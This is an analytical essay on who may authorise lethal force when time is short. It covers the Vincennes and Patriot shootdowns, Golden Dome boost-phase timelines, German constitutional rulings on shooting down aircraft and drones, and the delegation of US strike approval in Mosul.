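Fogarty reconstructed the engagement from the tapes of Aegis, the ship's radar and weapons computer system:

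| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas with a civilian code | Marked it "unknown-assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | Climbing through 6,160 feet, civilian code only | Reported a military code and an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 feet | Told Less they meant to fire at 20 miles |
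| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 feet, climbing | Rogers held fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 feet, climbing | Reported that it was descending; Rogers decided to fire |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 feet, climbing | Launched two missiles |

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought he really had less than a minute, starting when the aircraft came within ten miles. For most of that time Rogers was also managing the gun battle, with one of his two main guns jammed and the ship heeling in a hard turn at 30 knots.

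The crew of the Vincennes probably mistook the airliner for an F-14 because of a badly aimed query. In identification friend or foe (IFF), a ship sends a coded signal and an aircraft's transponder replies. An operator selected the airliner on his console as it took off and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, but the device that read the replies stayed pointed at the airport, where a military aircraft on the ground could have replied.

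The reports of a descent are harder to explain. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who have already decided what is happening misread new evidence to fit. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude in real time, so he relied on what people told him. His air warfare adviser had the correct altitude on his own console but did not check it. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis.

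The senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, and argued that without the F-14 report the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and the crew would have acted in much the same way. Crowe meant this as a defence of Rogers, but his view is more disturbing than Crist's because it implies that the crew could have shot down an airliner just because it was assumed hostile in the first minute and failed to answer the radio.

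Officers could still use their own judgment despite the label. The captain of the USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, watched the same aircraft and judged it no threat because it was not heading for his ship, it was emitting no fighter radar, and F-14s were poor at attacking ships. Men in his operations room thought it was an airliner. On the Vincennes itself, an officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

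Crowe first told the public that the plane had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor. Both statements were wrong, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, and the tapes corrected the record within weeks. Frank Carlucci, the civilian defence secretary, promised better displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, and no one faced discipline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Fogarty, who worked for Crist's command, recommended leaving the rules of engagement unchanged, and Carlucci accepted the recommendation. The published report omits the text of those rules, so voters could learn almost to the second what the crew had done but could not judge the orders.

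### Patriot in the 2003 Iraq war

Fifteen years after the Vincennes shootdown, Patriot crews trusted a system that had misidentified friendly aircraft as missiles. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members. The system had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. In a second shootdown, a Patriot killed the pilot of an American F/A-18, which the system had classified as a ballistic missile.

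The battery that shot down the Tornado did not need anyone's permission to fire. A British minister told Parliament that it had been following its self-defence rules of engagement, and blamed a failure of the jet's IFF and the wide criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, among other things (Hansard (2004)). The crew had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal reported that it was also working alone, because some of its communications equipment was still on its way to the Gulf. With that equipment, the crew might have learned from other units that a British jet was returning to base.

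According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's screen showed operators the computer's conclusions as icons instead of the raw evidence, so a misclassified Tornado looked like a missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, described the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and found that the army had trained operators to trust the software. An army briefing reported by Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) added that twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' awareness of aircraft. A person may well have approved the shot at the Tornado, but had little basis for refusing it.

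The board thought the design suited a heavy missile attack, but few missiles came. Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the war, all probably successfully, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. Patriot's two wrongful shootdowns amounted to about one in 20,000 flights, but they made up 18 per cent of its engagements because there were so few real targets. The Army Research Laboratory called that rate unacceptable. Anyone setting such a system in advance has to estimate both how well it recognises an enemy and how many friendly aircraft will fly past it.

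The board's public summary does not give the time available for the F/A-18 shot or identify who approved it. The full report is classified. The board recommended more operator oversight and control for Patriot, which makes Patriot an awkward precedent for the next system.

### Golden Dome and the seconds left to decide

President Donald Trump ordered Golden Dome, a missile shield for the US homeland, in January 2025. It is meant to combine existing radars and interceptors with new ones, including interceptors in orbit, and to stop Chinese and Russian missiles as well as North Korean ones. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts its cost at about $185 billion through 2035 (Guetlein (2026), in *On Fiscal Year 2027 Missile Defense Activities*) and aims for a first operational capability by summer 2028.

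The tightest deadline is in the boost phase, when a missile's engines are still burning. The missile is then bright and easy to see, and it has not yet released warheads or decoys. The window for a hit is a few minutes at best, according to Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome ‘affordability’ hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI*. How much of it is left for a decision is a matter of subtraction:

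seconds to decide = burn time − detection and tracking time − interceptor flight time.

The figures below are assumptions chosen to fit that window. Each interceptor starts 550 km from the point of impact and averages 5 km a second, so it flies for 110 seconds.

| | Fast-burning missile | Slow-burning missile |
|---|---|---|
| Burn time | 180 s | 300 s |
| Detection and tracking | 50 s | 60 s |
| Interceptor flight | 110 s | 110 s |
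| Left to decide | 20 s | 130 s |

Rogers, sitting in his own operations room, took 220 seconds from first warning to decision, which is longer than the fast missile's entire burn. A president would have to come to the line, hear what the satellites had detected and understand the choice, and then someone would have to pass the answer to the interceptor. These steps would not fit into the 20 seconds available in the fast case. In the slow case, which allows 130 seconds, a president who was already on the line and briefed might manage to approve one shot. A large attack would involve dozens or hundreds of missiles, and dividing 130 seconds among 50 of them leaves 2.6 seconds for each.

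Engineers could give someone another 30 seconds to decide, but this would cut the interceptor's flight to 80 seconds and its reach from 550 km to 400 km. The area that one satellite covers is proportional to the square of its reach, so the shield would need about 1.9 times as many satellites. Even then, the president would not be able to take part in the decision.

A president could still make other decisions in advance, when there is time to deliberate. These include whether the boost-phase interceptors are armed in peacetime or only in a crisis, which launch areas they cover, what happens when a country has given notice of a space launch, and when the permission to fire expires.

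Missile defence is too fast for human decisions in only part of Golden Dome, because the later layers leave more time to decide. Most of a Russian missile's half-hour flight is midcourse, after the engines have stopped. The Space Force has asked companies for midcourse interceptors as well as boost-phase ones, and a human decision is much more feasible in midcourse, at least against a small attack.

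### What role is left for people

Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon research official, draws the strongest conclusion from the timelines, arguing that the system's command and control must be fully autonomous and make decisions without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). The timelines support her view for assigning interceptors to missiles during boost. They do not show that a machine should decide when the system is armed, or that midcourse shots need the same treatment.

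Dan Wald of Booz Allen Hamilton, a defence contractor, proposes moving people from in the loop to on the loop. Software would recommend interceptions and a small crew would supervise, which he thinks could cut the people needed from a dozen to "two men in a can" (Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025)). If 100 missiles were launched at once and the crew had 20 seconds, two supervisors dividing the missiles between them would have less than half a second for each, so in practice they could only veto all the interceptions or none. That power is worth having, particularly against a false alarm, but it is much cruder control than "on the loop" suggests. Patriot crews also had more time than that and still deferred to the software.

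The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* accepts that decisions will be made at machine speed and focuses on keeping evidence for later review. It argues that at that speed "governance is whatever was specified before the crisis", and proposes that Pentagon contracts require each system to log what it observed and how confident it was, the options it considered and how it scored them, and the model version in use. It also calls for a named authority who can order, override and answer for decisions about allocating space systems in an emergency, with the legal basis settled in advance.

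The Vincennes inquiry is good evidence for this. Without the tapes, the navy would have had only the accounts of several witnesses who sincerely believed that an F-14 had been diving. The inquiry also shows that a log can miss the most important people. Investigators could not extract data from the display system that Rogers and his senior advisers used, so they never established what those officers had called up on their consoles.

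At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 27 April, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026), officials did not say who would authorise Golden Dome to fire, and no senator asked them. Angus King of Maine pressed them on the cost, on why deterrence was no longer enough and on how the shield would work. Jacky Rosen of Nevada asked about hacking and jamming. Guetlein said that the programme would automate its defences and use artificial intelligence to get "a better fire control solution", but nobody asked whether a person would approve it.

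In his written testimony, he promises to "expand decision space" and to give the president "real options in crisis and conflict". This is reasonable as a claim about retaliation, because a president who expects the shield to stop one or two missiles has less reason to launch a nuclear reply within minutes. Civilian control over the decision to retaliate could therefore grow while civilian control over interception shrinks, which might be a good trade. But he does not present it as a trade or discuss who would give up what.

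The shield's likely chain of command is clearer than how much authority each level will have. A new joint task force will run the shield from day to day for the head of Northern Command, the headquarters responsible for defending North America. Dan Karbler, a retired general who once led the army's missile defence command, wants policy to "push down the authorities to the lowest level possible" (CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In* (2026)). If his view prevails, the power to fire may rest with a duty crew, or with software that a duty crew has switched on.

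### Is defence the easy case?

Many people who distrust autonomous weapons make an exception for missile defence. A defensive system fires only when something attacks, it usually destroys an unmanned target, and hesitation can be fatal. In 1991 a software fault stopped a Patriot battery at Dhahran from tracking an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans, according to a congressional audit quoted by The Register (2004). The exception seems right for a gun that protects a ship from sea-skimming missiles in empty water.

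It depends heavily on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that failing to fire at a real attacker costs M lives, that firing at an innocent aircraft costs F lives, and that p is the chance that the aircraft is innocent. Firing saves lives on average only if

p < M ÷ (M + F).

According to class slides on Patriot from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), a missed missile would kill thousands of people, while hitting a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If the figures are 1,000 and 10, a crew should fire even when it is 98 per cent sure the target is a friend. For the Vincennes, firing by mistake risked more deaths than failing to fire at an attacker. The attack on the Stark killed 37 sailors, and the Airbus carried 290 people. With those numbers, Rogers needed to be about 89 per cent sure that he faced an attacker before firing. The same type of weapon can therefore require very different levels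 of caution in different places, and deciding how to value a ship's crew against a possible airliner is a political judgment.

A boost-phase defence could mistake a satellite launch for a missile attack, a problem the Red Sea destroyers did not have. The interceptor would strike over or near the launching country, early in the rocket's flight, when its destination may still be uncertain. A rocket carrying a satellite produces a hot plume, as a missile does. Shooting down an uncrewed rocket by mistake would kill nobody, but it would look to China or Russia like an American attack on its spacecraft.

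Debris from an interception can also fall on people outside the conflict. A missile aimed at a target 10,000 km away must reach roughly 7.2 km a second before its engines stop. If an interceptor wrecks the engine when the missile is travelling at 6 km a second but leaves the warhead intact, the warhead can still fly about 5,300 km (ignoring air resistance) and land in a country along its path. Authorising software to fire interceptors would also allow it to impose that risk on a third state.

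An interceptor agile enough to catch an accelerating rocket could probably also hit a satellite, which follows a predictable orbit. The Space Review notes that such interceptors make defence harder to distinguish from pre-emption, and that automatic cueing makes American intentions even harder for an adversary to read. A president could limit the delegated authority to rising missiles and reserve any shot at a satellite for a human decision. Foreign governments would have to take that limit on trust, because they could observe only the hardware.

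The meaning of "defence" is widening. When King asked Guetlein what the shield would use against Chinese missiles, the general's list included "left-of-launch" capabilities, which are used before a missile leaves the ground. In the industry briefing that Defense One described, the phrase meant gathering and sharing intelligence early, but in missile defence it can also cover attacks on launchers and their control systems. An attack on a launcher in another country would be a resort to force. The case for delegating boost-phase shots does not support delegating such an attack, because the 20-second clock starts only when the missile's engine ignites.

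## Who may order an aircraft or drone shot down at home

An aircraft that looks like a threat over a country's own cities may be full of its citizens, and the law may restrict what soldiers can do there. German judges have ruled on whether anyone may order a hijacked airliner shot down, and on whether one minister may, when time is short, take a decision that the constitution gives to the whole cabinet.

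### The airliner judgment of 2006

On 5 January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone. He landed once the authorities had met his demand for a telephone call. This incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to Germany's Aviation Security Act of 11 January 2005. Section 14(3) let the defence minister order the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if someone evidently meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop the attack.

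The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared the section void after six people who often flew challenged it. The court's main ground was human dignity, because a state that kills passengers to save others treats them as objects, as the hijackers already do. It rejected the usual arguments that passengers consent to being shot down when they board and that people with minutes to live have a weaker right to life. The state must also protect people on the ground, but only by means the constitution allows.

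A second argument was that a minister would know too little about the situation on board. An association of pilots told the court that fighters can approach a suspect aircraft only to a limited extent, so any view of the hijackers' aims would generally remain speculative to the end. A cabin crew union added that the situation can change within seconds, while reports must pass from the cabin to the cockpit and then to the ground. The court accepted both points. Time pressure therefore weakened the case for the power, because a minister with less time to decide would also have less information.

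No German authority may now order an airliner shot down with innocent people aboard, so the level of delegation does not matter in that case. The judges had no such objection to shooting down an aircraft that is unmanned or carries only attackers.

### Lack of time and the cabinet's decision

The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, lets soldiers help the police in a natural disaster or a "particularly grave accident", which can include a deliberate attack on a catastrophic scale. If the emergency affects one federal state, that state asks for help. If it affects several, Article 35(3) lets the federal government, which the Basic Law defines as the chancellor and the ministers together, send troops without a request.

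The 2005 act added an exception for emergencies affecting several states. If the cabinet could not decide in time, the defence minister would decide in consultation with the interior minister and obtain the cabinet's decision afterwards. In its explanatory memorandum, the government said it expected this to be the usual course. The argument was that an attack from the air leaves only minutes and a cabinet needs longer, so one minister must be able to act.

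Bavaria and Hesse challenged the act, and the court's two chambers disagreed about parts of it, so all the judges sat together to settle the law. Nobody, including the government, submitted a statement at that stage. The Federal Constitutional Court (2012) nevertheless answered the main arguments for the shortcut:

- Article 35(3) is meant to counter threats effectively. The judges replied that its wording is unequivocal, and that its drafters deliberately allowed troops at home only under narrow conditions, after long and bitter debate. A gap in protection was no reason to depart from the text.
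- The defence minister commands the armed forces. Article 35(3) is the more specific rule, so it prevails.
- The court had accepted unwritten emergency powers before. It had done so only where the Basic Law did not expressly say who decides. Where the drafters wanted a substitute for urgent cases, as with searches of homes, they wrote one in.

The cabinet could not delegate its power either, because office-holders may not give away a power that the constitution assigns to them. On 20 March 2013 the Federal Constitutional Court applied this reasoning in *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse* (2013) and struck down the minister's power to act in urgent cases.

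The 2006 judgment had already rejected the government's case for giving the decision to someone who could act quickly enough to meet the threat. The judges wrote that if there is usually no time for the cabinet to decide, the armed forces generally cannot take such measures in the way Article 35(3) requires. They left the decision with the cabinet, as the constitution specifies, and accepted that some threats would develop too quickly for it to respond.

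One judge, Reinhard Gaier, agreed that the decision belonged to the cabinet but thought this was unworkable alongside another part of the 2012 decision, in which his colleagues overturned the 2006 ruling that troops in a disaster emergency could never use military weapons. He called it "simply dysfunctional" to give a slow collective body power over threats where any delay does harm, and inferred that the drafters of the constitution had never meant to allow such weapons. Because German airspace is so small, he expected the cabinet hardly ever to decide in time. If the country wanted these weapons to be useful, it would have to amend the constitution, and an earlier attempt had failed to win the necessary majority.

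### The 2026 drone amendment

Germany's federal criminal police recorded more than 1,000 suspicious drone flights in 2025. Under the old law, troops helping the police prevent a catastrophe could not shoot down an aircraft. They could force it away or fire warning shots, but warning shots are of little use against a drone.

The German government's 2025 bill to amend the Aviation Security Act, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes*, allows troops to use weapons or jammers against unmanned aircraft to prevent a catastrophe. When the emergency is confined to one federal state, it also moves the decision to deploy troops from the defence minister personally to the Defence Ministry, which can delegate it internally. The minister previously had to consult the interior minister, which the government considered too slow. The ministry now only has to inform the Interior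 Ministry.

The lower house passed the bill unchanged on 26 February 2026, as the Bundestag's *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026) records. The governing conservatives and Social Democrats voted for it together with the far-right AfD, according to Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026).

Who decides now depends on where the drone is, who sent it and how much damage it threatens:

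| Situation | Who decides on military action | Cabinet decision needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone over or near a military site | The armed forces, under their own law on guarding bases | No |
| Lesser danger elsewhere | The police; the armed forces may lend equipment and technical help | No |
| Imminent catastrophe in one federal state | The Defence Ministry, at that state's request | No |
| Imminent catastrophe across several states | The federal cabinet | Yes |
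| Military drone sent by a foreign state | The armed forces, under the defence minister's command | No |

The amendment complies with the wording of the 2013 ruling because it does not change the cabinet's power. The federal government argues that the Basic Law does not specify who decides in an emergency in one state. It also cites the court's case law to argue that the head of the air force may be given powers over individual measures. But that case law covers steps within a deployment, such as forcing an aircraft to land, whereas the amendment lets officials decide whether to deploy troops. The judges did not have to consider this larger step in 2013, when the act still gave the decision to the minister.

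Some civilian control remains, because Germany's defence ministry cannot use this power until an elected state government asks for help, and the minister still commands the armed forces. Review is weaker. *Abwehr von Drohnen durch die Bundeswehr im Inland* (2025), a briefing by parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that the government saw no need for an expiry date or a later evaluation, and that parliament does not have to approve deployments inside Germany.

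The act also sets looser conditions for firing than the government's explanatory memorandum describes. According to the memorandum, troops may fire only if a drone is evidently aimed at people or critical infrastructure and nothing else will stop it. The act's new section requires only that they act to prevent a particularly grave accident and keep the force proportionate.

### American generals and base commanders

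On 11 September 2001 the American order to shoot down hijacked airliners needed no cabinet vote, but it still came too late. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, found that Vice-President Dick Cheney passed on permission to shoot shortly after 10:10. At 10:31 it reached the air defence headquarters directing the fighters, but officers there did not relay it to the pilots because they were unsure how the pilots should act on it. The last hijacked airliner had crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03. The commission estimated that it would otherwise have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23.

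President George W. Bush then delegated the decision. The New York Times reported on 27 September 2001 that two air force generals, one in Florida responsible for the 48 contiguous states and one in Alaska, could order an airliner shot down as a last resort if there was no time to reach the president or the defence secretary. Eisenhower had set the same condition for nuclear weapons, but the public learned of Bush's arrangement within weeks, whereas it had taken four decades to learn of Eisenhower's. Bush's arrangement assumed that a government may kill passengers to save people on the ground, which the German court rejected. It also left the problem of knowledge unsolved, because the generals would know no more than the president about what was happening inside a hijacked plane.

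The United States has delegated further for drones. On 8 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed guidance on drones over American territory that replaced about ten older memoranda. According to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a Pentagon fact sheet, commanders may now act beyond the fence line of their bases, unauthorised surveillance now counts as a threat, and more officials, in more places, may now decide which sites and assets qualify for protection. The department "intentionally did not provide overly prescriptive engagement criteria", and gave commanders 60 days to write procedures for their own installations.

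A civilian granted the authority, but officers write much of the detail about when to use it. This might produce sensible local rules, since a commander beside a busy airport needs different rules from one in the desert. It also leaves officers to settle a partly political question. "Unauthorised surveillance" could describe a drone filming a base whether it belongs to a foreign spy, a journalist or a teenager.

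The American guidance protects military sites and assets, and Germany is nearly as permissive on its own bases. Comparing this guidance with the German cabinet rule therefore does not show that America trusts its officers and Germany does not. Under a 1965 law, German troops may disable a drone of any origin over or near a base, with firearms if the law's conditions are met. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages note that this power does not stop exactly at the boundary of the secured area, and they give spying as an example of what can trigger it. The two countries differ more over stadiums, power stations and civilian airports, where German law treats the use of soldiers as an exception that needs its own justification.

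### Why a drone and an airliner justify different levels of delegation

The formula that set the Vincennes's threshold for firing can also be applied here. Suppose a hijacked airliner threatens 1,000 people on the ground and carries 150, who would die anyway in a real attack. Under the formula, shooting it down is permissible even if it is 86 per cent likely to be harmless. The German court would not permit this calculation at all. Even someone who accepts the calculation should want the most accountable person available to estimate the likelihood of an attack and to answer for that estimate afterwards.

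Shooting down a small drone by mistake usually destroys only someone's camera drone, so weak evidence is enough and a minister's judgment would add little. The number of flights matters too, since 1,000 suspicious flights a year is nearly three a day. Both points favour letting a trained officer on the spot decide, under published conditions and with a record that others can check.

This holds only if the officer is right that nobody is on board. An early label determines what the officer may do later, as it did for the crew of the Vincennes, and a light aircraft on radar at night may look similar to a large drone. Falling debris is another exception. In the German government's leading example, a drone is heading for a crowd, and the wreckage, and perhaps the explosive, would fall on the people the shot was meant to save.

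### Is a collective decision unworkable at speed?

Many attacks that are too fast for a cabinet to decide on are also too fast for a minister. Suppose a small drone is detected 3 km away, flying at 30 metres per second. It arrives in 100 seconds, which is too soon for either to decide. Suppose instead that an airliner is 100 km from a city, flying at 220 metres per second. That leaves about seven and a half minutes. A minister might decide in that time and a cabinet would not, but shooting down an airliner with passengers aboard is illegal in Germany whoever orders it. The Frankfurt hijacking lasted long enough for ministers to confer by telephone, and a quick decision to fire would have killed a man who was about to land.

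The power that the court struck down would therefore have helped only when an aircraft carrying only attackers, or a large drone, threatened several federal states with several minutes' warning. If a foreign state had clearly sent the drone, the armed forces could treat the response as national defence, without a cabinet vote under Article 35. But the research service says this requires attribution beyond doubt, and Reuters reports that the pilots are often untraceable. Officers may have to work out who is entitled to decide before they know whether a foreign state sent the drone.

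The German rule is rigid mainly because of when the cabinet must decide. The Federal Constitutional Court forbids deploying troops until a catastrophe is under way, and the cabinet cannot delegate its power. Troops may stand ready at a summit, but ministers cannot approve conditions for shooting down drones in advance. If they could, the decision would be both collective and fast, as it is with rules of engagement. The ban is meant to keep armed soldiers out of domestic politics, and Gaier thought even the court's limits were too vague to keep them away from demonstrations. An amendment restricted to unmanned aircraft could allow advance approval at less risk, but it would need a two-thirds majority in both houses.

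In August 2026, a drone carrying military explosive struck the wing of a Ukrainian transport aircraft at Leipzig/Halle airport but failed to explode, according to *Deutschland umgehend besser gegen Drohnen sichern*, a motion by the Green members of parliament von Notz, Mihalic and colleagues (2026). The attack revived the argument, and politicians debated whether the armed forces should take over drone defence. An expert cited by Volmer (2026), in *Muss die Bundeswehr die Drohnenabwehr übernehmen?*, thought that drones steered through a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot stop, would overwhelm the police. The law professor Groh (2026), in *Im Zweifel ist alles Verteidigung*, replied that Germany needs neither a constitutional amendment nor a wider definition of defence, provided that police and soldiers train together for such crises.

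The sensors at Leipzig's airport never detected the drone, so nobody at any level had a decision to make. The incident therefore gives little support to the view that slow decisions are to blame. The Greens asked for a live picture of low-altitude airspace and for the Federal Police to take charge of drone defence, because they thought the amended act had still not settled who was responsible.

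## Who approves American air strikes: Mosul and the campaigns outside war zones

American presidents and their generals have used directives to move the power to approve air strikes abroad up and down the chain of command. They have done so both in the war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria and in smaller campaigns in places such as Somalia and Yemen. Presidents face no rule on approving these strikes comparable to the German constitution's, which fixes who may send troops into action at home.

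### How expected deaths set the approver's rank

American forces call the officer who can approve a strike the target engagement authority. That officer may be a brigadier general in a command post or a four-star general on another continent, depending largely on how many civilians the staff expect the strike to kill. Some targets need the approval of the defence secretary or the president.

The staff work out that number using a method called collateral damage estimation. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a set of briefing slides, reduces it to five questions. Can I positively identify the target? Are there civilians or protected buildings within the weapon's reach? Could I spare them with a different weapon or method of attack? If not, how many civilians will I injure or kill? Is that excessive, and do I have to pass the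 decision to a higher commander?

Analysts usually reach the fourth question only if they cannot find a way to spare nearby buildings, for instance with a smaller bomb or a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground. They then use a formula from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015):

expected casualties = floor area × share affected × people per unit of area × casualty factor.

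For a precision bomb, the casualty factor for a neighbouring building is 1 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the bomb's hazard radius, and 0.25 if the building lies only in the outer half. A hypothetical house has 2,000 square feet of floor, half of it within the radius, and 12 people per 1,000 square feet at night. That puts 12 people within the radius, so the estimate is 12 casualties with the higher factor and 3 with the lower one.

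The commander compares the casualty estimate with a limit in the rules of engagement, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If the limit is ten, a strike with an estimate of 12 must go to a higher headquarters for approval, while one with an estimate of 3 can be approved locally. Moving the aim point a few metres could reduce the estimate from 12 to 3. The limit therefore rewards a commander for choosing a safer attack, but it also gives hurried staff a reason to prefer whichever assumptions keep the decision local.

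The limits began with an argument over one target. Peter Gersten, a former deputy commander of the campaign against Islamic State, told Defense Daily that a drone found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, leaving his house in Kandahar on the first night of the Afghan war in 2001. The air commander wanted to strike. A lawyer at Central Command, the Florida headquarters that runs American operations in the Middle East, objected that the four people around Omar were civilians. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and Afghan officials later said he had died of tuberculosis in 2013.

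Officers tell this story as a warning about distant headquarters, but distance was not the problem, since the lawyer answered while Omar was still in view. The two sides disagreed about who the four people were. Central Command's remedy was to agree a number with the president in advance, so that a commander with a limit of six could strike a target with four possible civilians beside it. This was pre-delegation with a numerical condition, and it let a political leader decide how many deaths to tolerate without seeing each target. (Israel has also set numerical limits on expected civilian deaths in Gaza.)

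The number was 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and zero for most targets during much of Barack Obama's presidency. The Pentagon abolished the limits in 2018, saying they were neither effective nor useful. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch disagreed, because the limits had forced commanders and their superiors to discuss what was acceptable.

The method also leaves out secondary explosions, such as a hidden arms store going off, and passers-by whom nobody could have predicted. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn commanders never to treat the estimate as a precise casualty count.

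### From Florida to the front line

Until late 2015, nearly every strike on Islamic State that put civilians at risk needed formal approval from the four-star general in Florida, according to Military Times. The Pentagon then began to let Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, the commander in Iraq, and in some cases officers below him, approve more of these strikes. Officials told Military Times that the rules now permitted up to ten civilian casualties in several areas. Such an area could be as small as a city block, and the permission might last only a few hours. The riskiest strikes still went to the White House for approval.

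Colonel Steve Warren, a military spokesman in Baghdad, said that headquarters had delegated approval of strikes gradually. Once it had seen the same kind of target often enough, such as oil trucks, it told commanders that they no longer needed to ask. Elected leaders had set the strategy, but in the later steps Warren described, senior officers decided how much they wanted to review.

By December 2016 Iraqi troops had been fighting in Mosul, the country's second city, for two months and were losing many men. On 26 December MacFarland's successor, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, went further than MacFarland with a directive that sent American advisers closer to the front and let some of them call in air strikes without going through a strike cell, the command post that normally vets such requests. CFJC Today's *US changes rules of engagement for Mosul fight in Iraq* (2017), an Associated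 Press report, describes one of these advisers, Lieutenant Colonel James Browning, working in a village south of the city. An Iraqi general phoned him with the rough position of some mortars, and Browning phoned colleagues at a nearby base and asked them to find and destroy the mortars. Earlier, he said, the request would have gone "through a whole bureaucracy and through Baghdad".

General Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, told Congress that the change let commanders delegate air power "down to the tactical edge". The Washington Times (2017) traced the change to the last days of the Obama administration. Donald Trump took office 25 days after Townsend signed the directive. Trump later said he had given the military "total authorization", but much of the delegation in Iraq predated his presidency.

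### The strike of 17 March 2017

The deadliest known strike of the campaign hit a house in al-Jadidah, a district of western Mosul. Brigadier General Matthew Isler of the US Air Force investigated it, and his *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (2017) traces the request for the strike from the street to the general who approved it.

Iraqi soldiers saw two snipers firing at them from the second storey. Their battalion and brigade commanders approved a request for a strike, and an Iraqi air controller prepared it with coalition advisers. The request then went to the strike cell in Erbil, in northern Iraq. The target engagement authority there chose a single 500-pound guided bomb with a delayed fuse, expecting the damage to stay on the second storey. The bomb fell at 8.24 in the morning. Defense Daily names John Richardson, an army brigadier general,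 as the officer who approved the strike.

The house collapsed. Isler concluded that the bomb had set off explosives that Islamic State had placed inside, which had more than four times the bomb's power. The blast killed 101 civilians sheltering on the lower floors and four in the house next door. Witnesses and reporters spoke of another 36 people, but Isler could not establish what had happened to them. A military casualty file published by Airwars (2022), a group that monitors civilian deaths, lists other counts: 61 dead according to the Iraqi army, at least 137 bodies according to rescue workers, and allegations of 230 to 520.

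Richardson did not know that the civilians were there, and Isler wrote that Richardson would not have approved the strike if he had known. Cloud cover had kept drones from watching the house on the two previous days, and the Iraqi observers had not seen anyone go in.

The casualty rule was therefore little help. It sends a decision to a higher rank when the casualty estimate is high, but the estimate counts only people whom someone has seen or predicted. If families are hidden in a house, the estimate can be low enough for a junior commander to approve the strike. The hidden explosives were another known gap in the estimation method.

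The strike is also poor evidence against the December directive. That directive let advisers bypass the strike cells, but this request went through a strike cell and a general approved it. Even under the older rules, the request might not have gone to Florida unless the presence of buildings alone had counted as a risk to civilians.

More time might have helped, whoever made the decision. Townsend told TIME that his forces had faced a "battlefield emergency" and decided within minutes, relying on what commanders at the front could see. Isler said that larger buildings nearby offered snipers a better view, which he took as a sign that Islamic State was baiting the coalition (Air Force Times, 2017). An analyst with an hour to review the strike might have wondered why the snipers had chosen that house, but Iraqi soldiers would have been under fire during that hour.

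After the strike, Townsend's forces looked for trapped civilians and began to see them, along with doors that fighters had welded shut. He admitted that some of these signs had probably been visible earlier. Just Security suggests that a senior commander may recognise a new enemy tactic before a local one does, because reports from the whole front reach the senior commander. That is a good argument for sending warnings down the chain quickly, but a weaker one for sending every strike request up, because the strike on the house was the sixth of 81 that day in support of the same Iraqi force, or about one every 18 minutes.

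### Did delegation raise civilian deaths?

Votel told Congress twelve days after the strike, "We have not relaxed the rules of engagement". Jim Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, said that the president had delegated authority "to the right levels" without changing the rules, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But the coalition's spokesman, Colonel John Dorrian, had confirmed to the Associated Press that the December directive adjusted them. Votel and Dorrian could both be right if Votel meant the limits on a strike and Dorrian meant who applied them. In that case, a congressman who heard only Votel's statement could easily have missed the change in who applied the limits.

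Critics pointed to the timing, and Axios quoted a suggestion that the December directive and a second one early in 2017 might explain the scale of the losses in Mosul. Deaths rose steeply. TIME cited an Airwars figure of as many as 1,062 civilians killed by American-led strikes in August 2017. In the spring of 2016, the Pentagon had acknowledged 26 for the whole war up to then. The two counts are not comparable, and a Pentagon official considered it virtually certain that the true toll was higher than 26.

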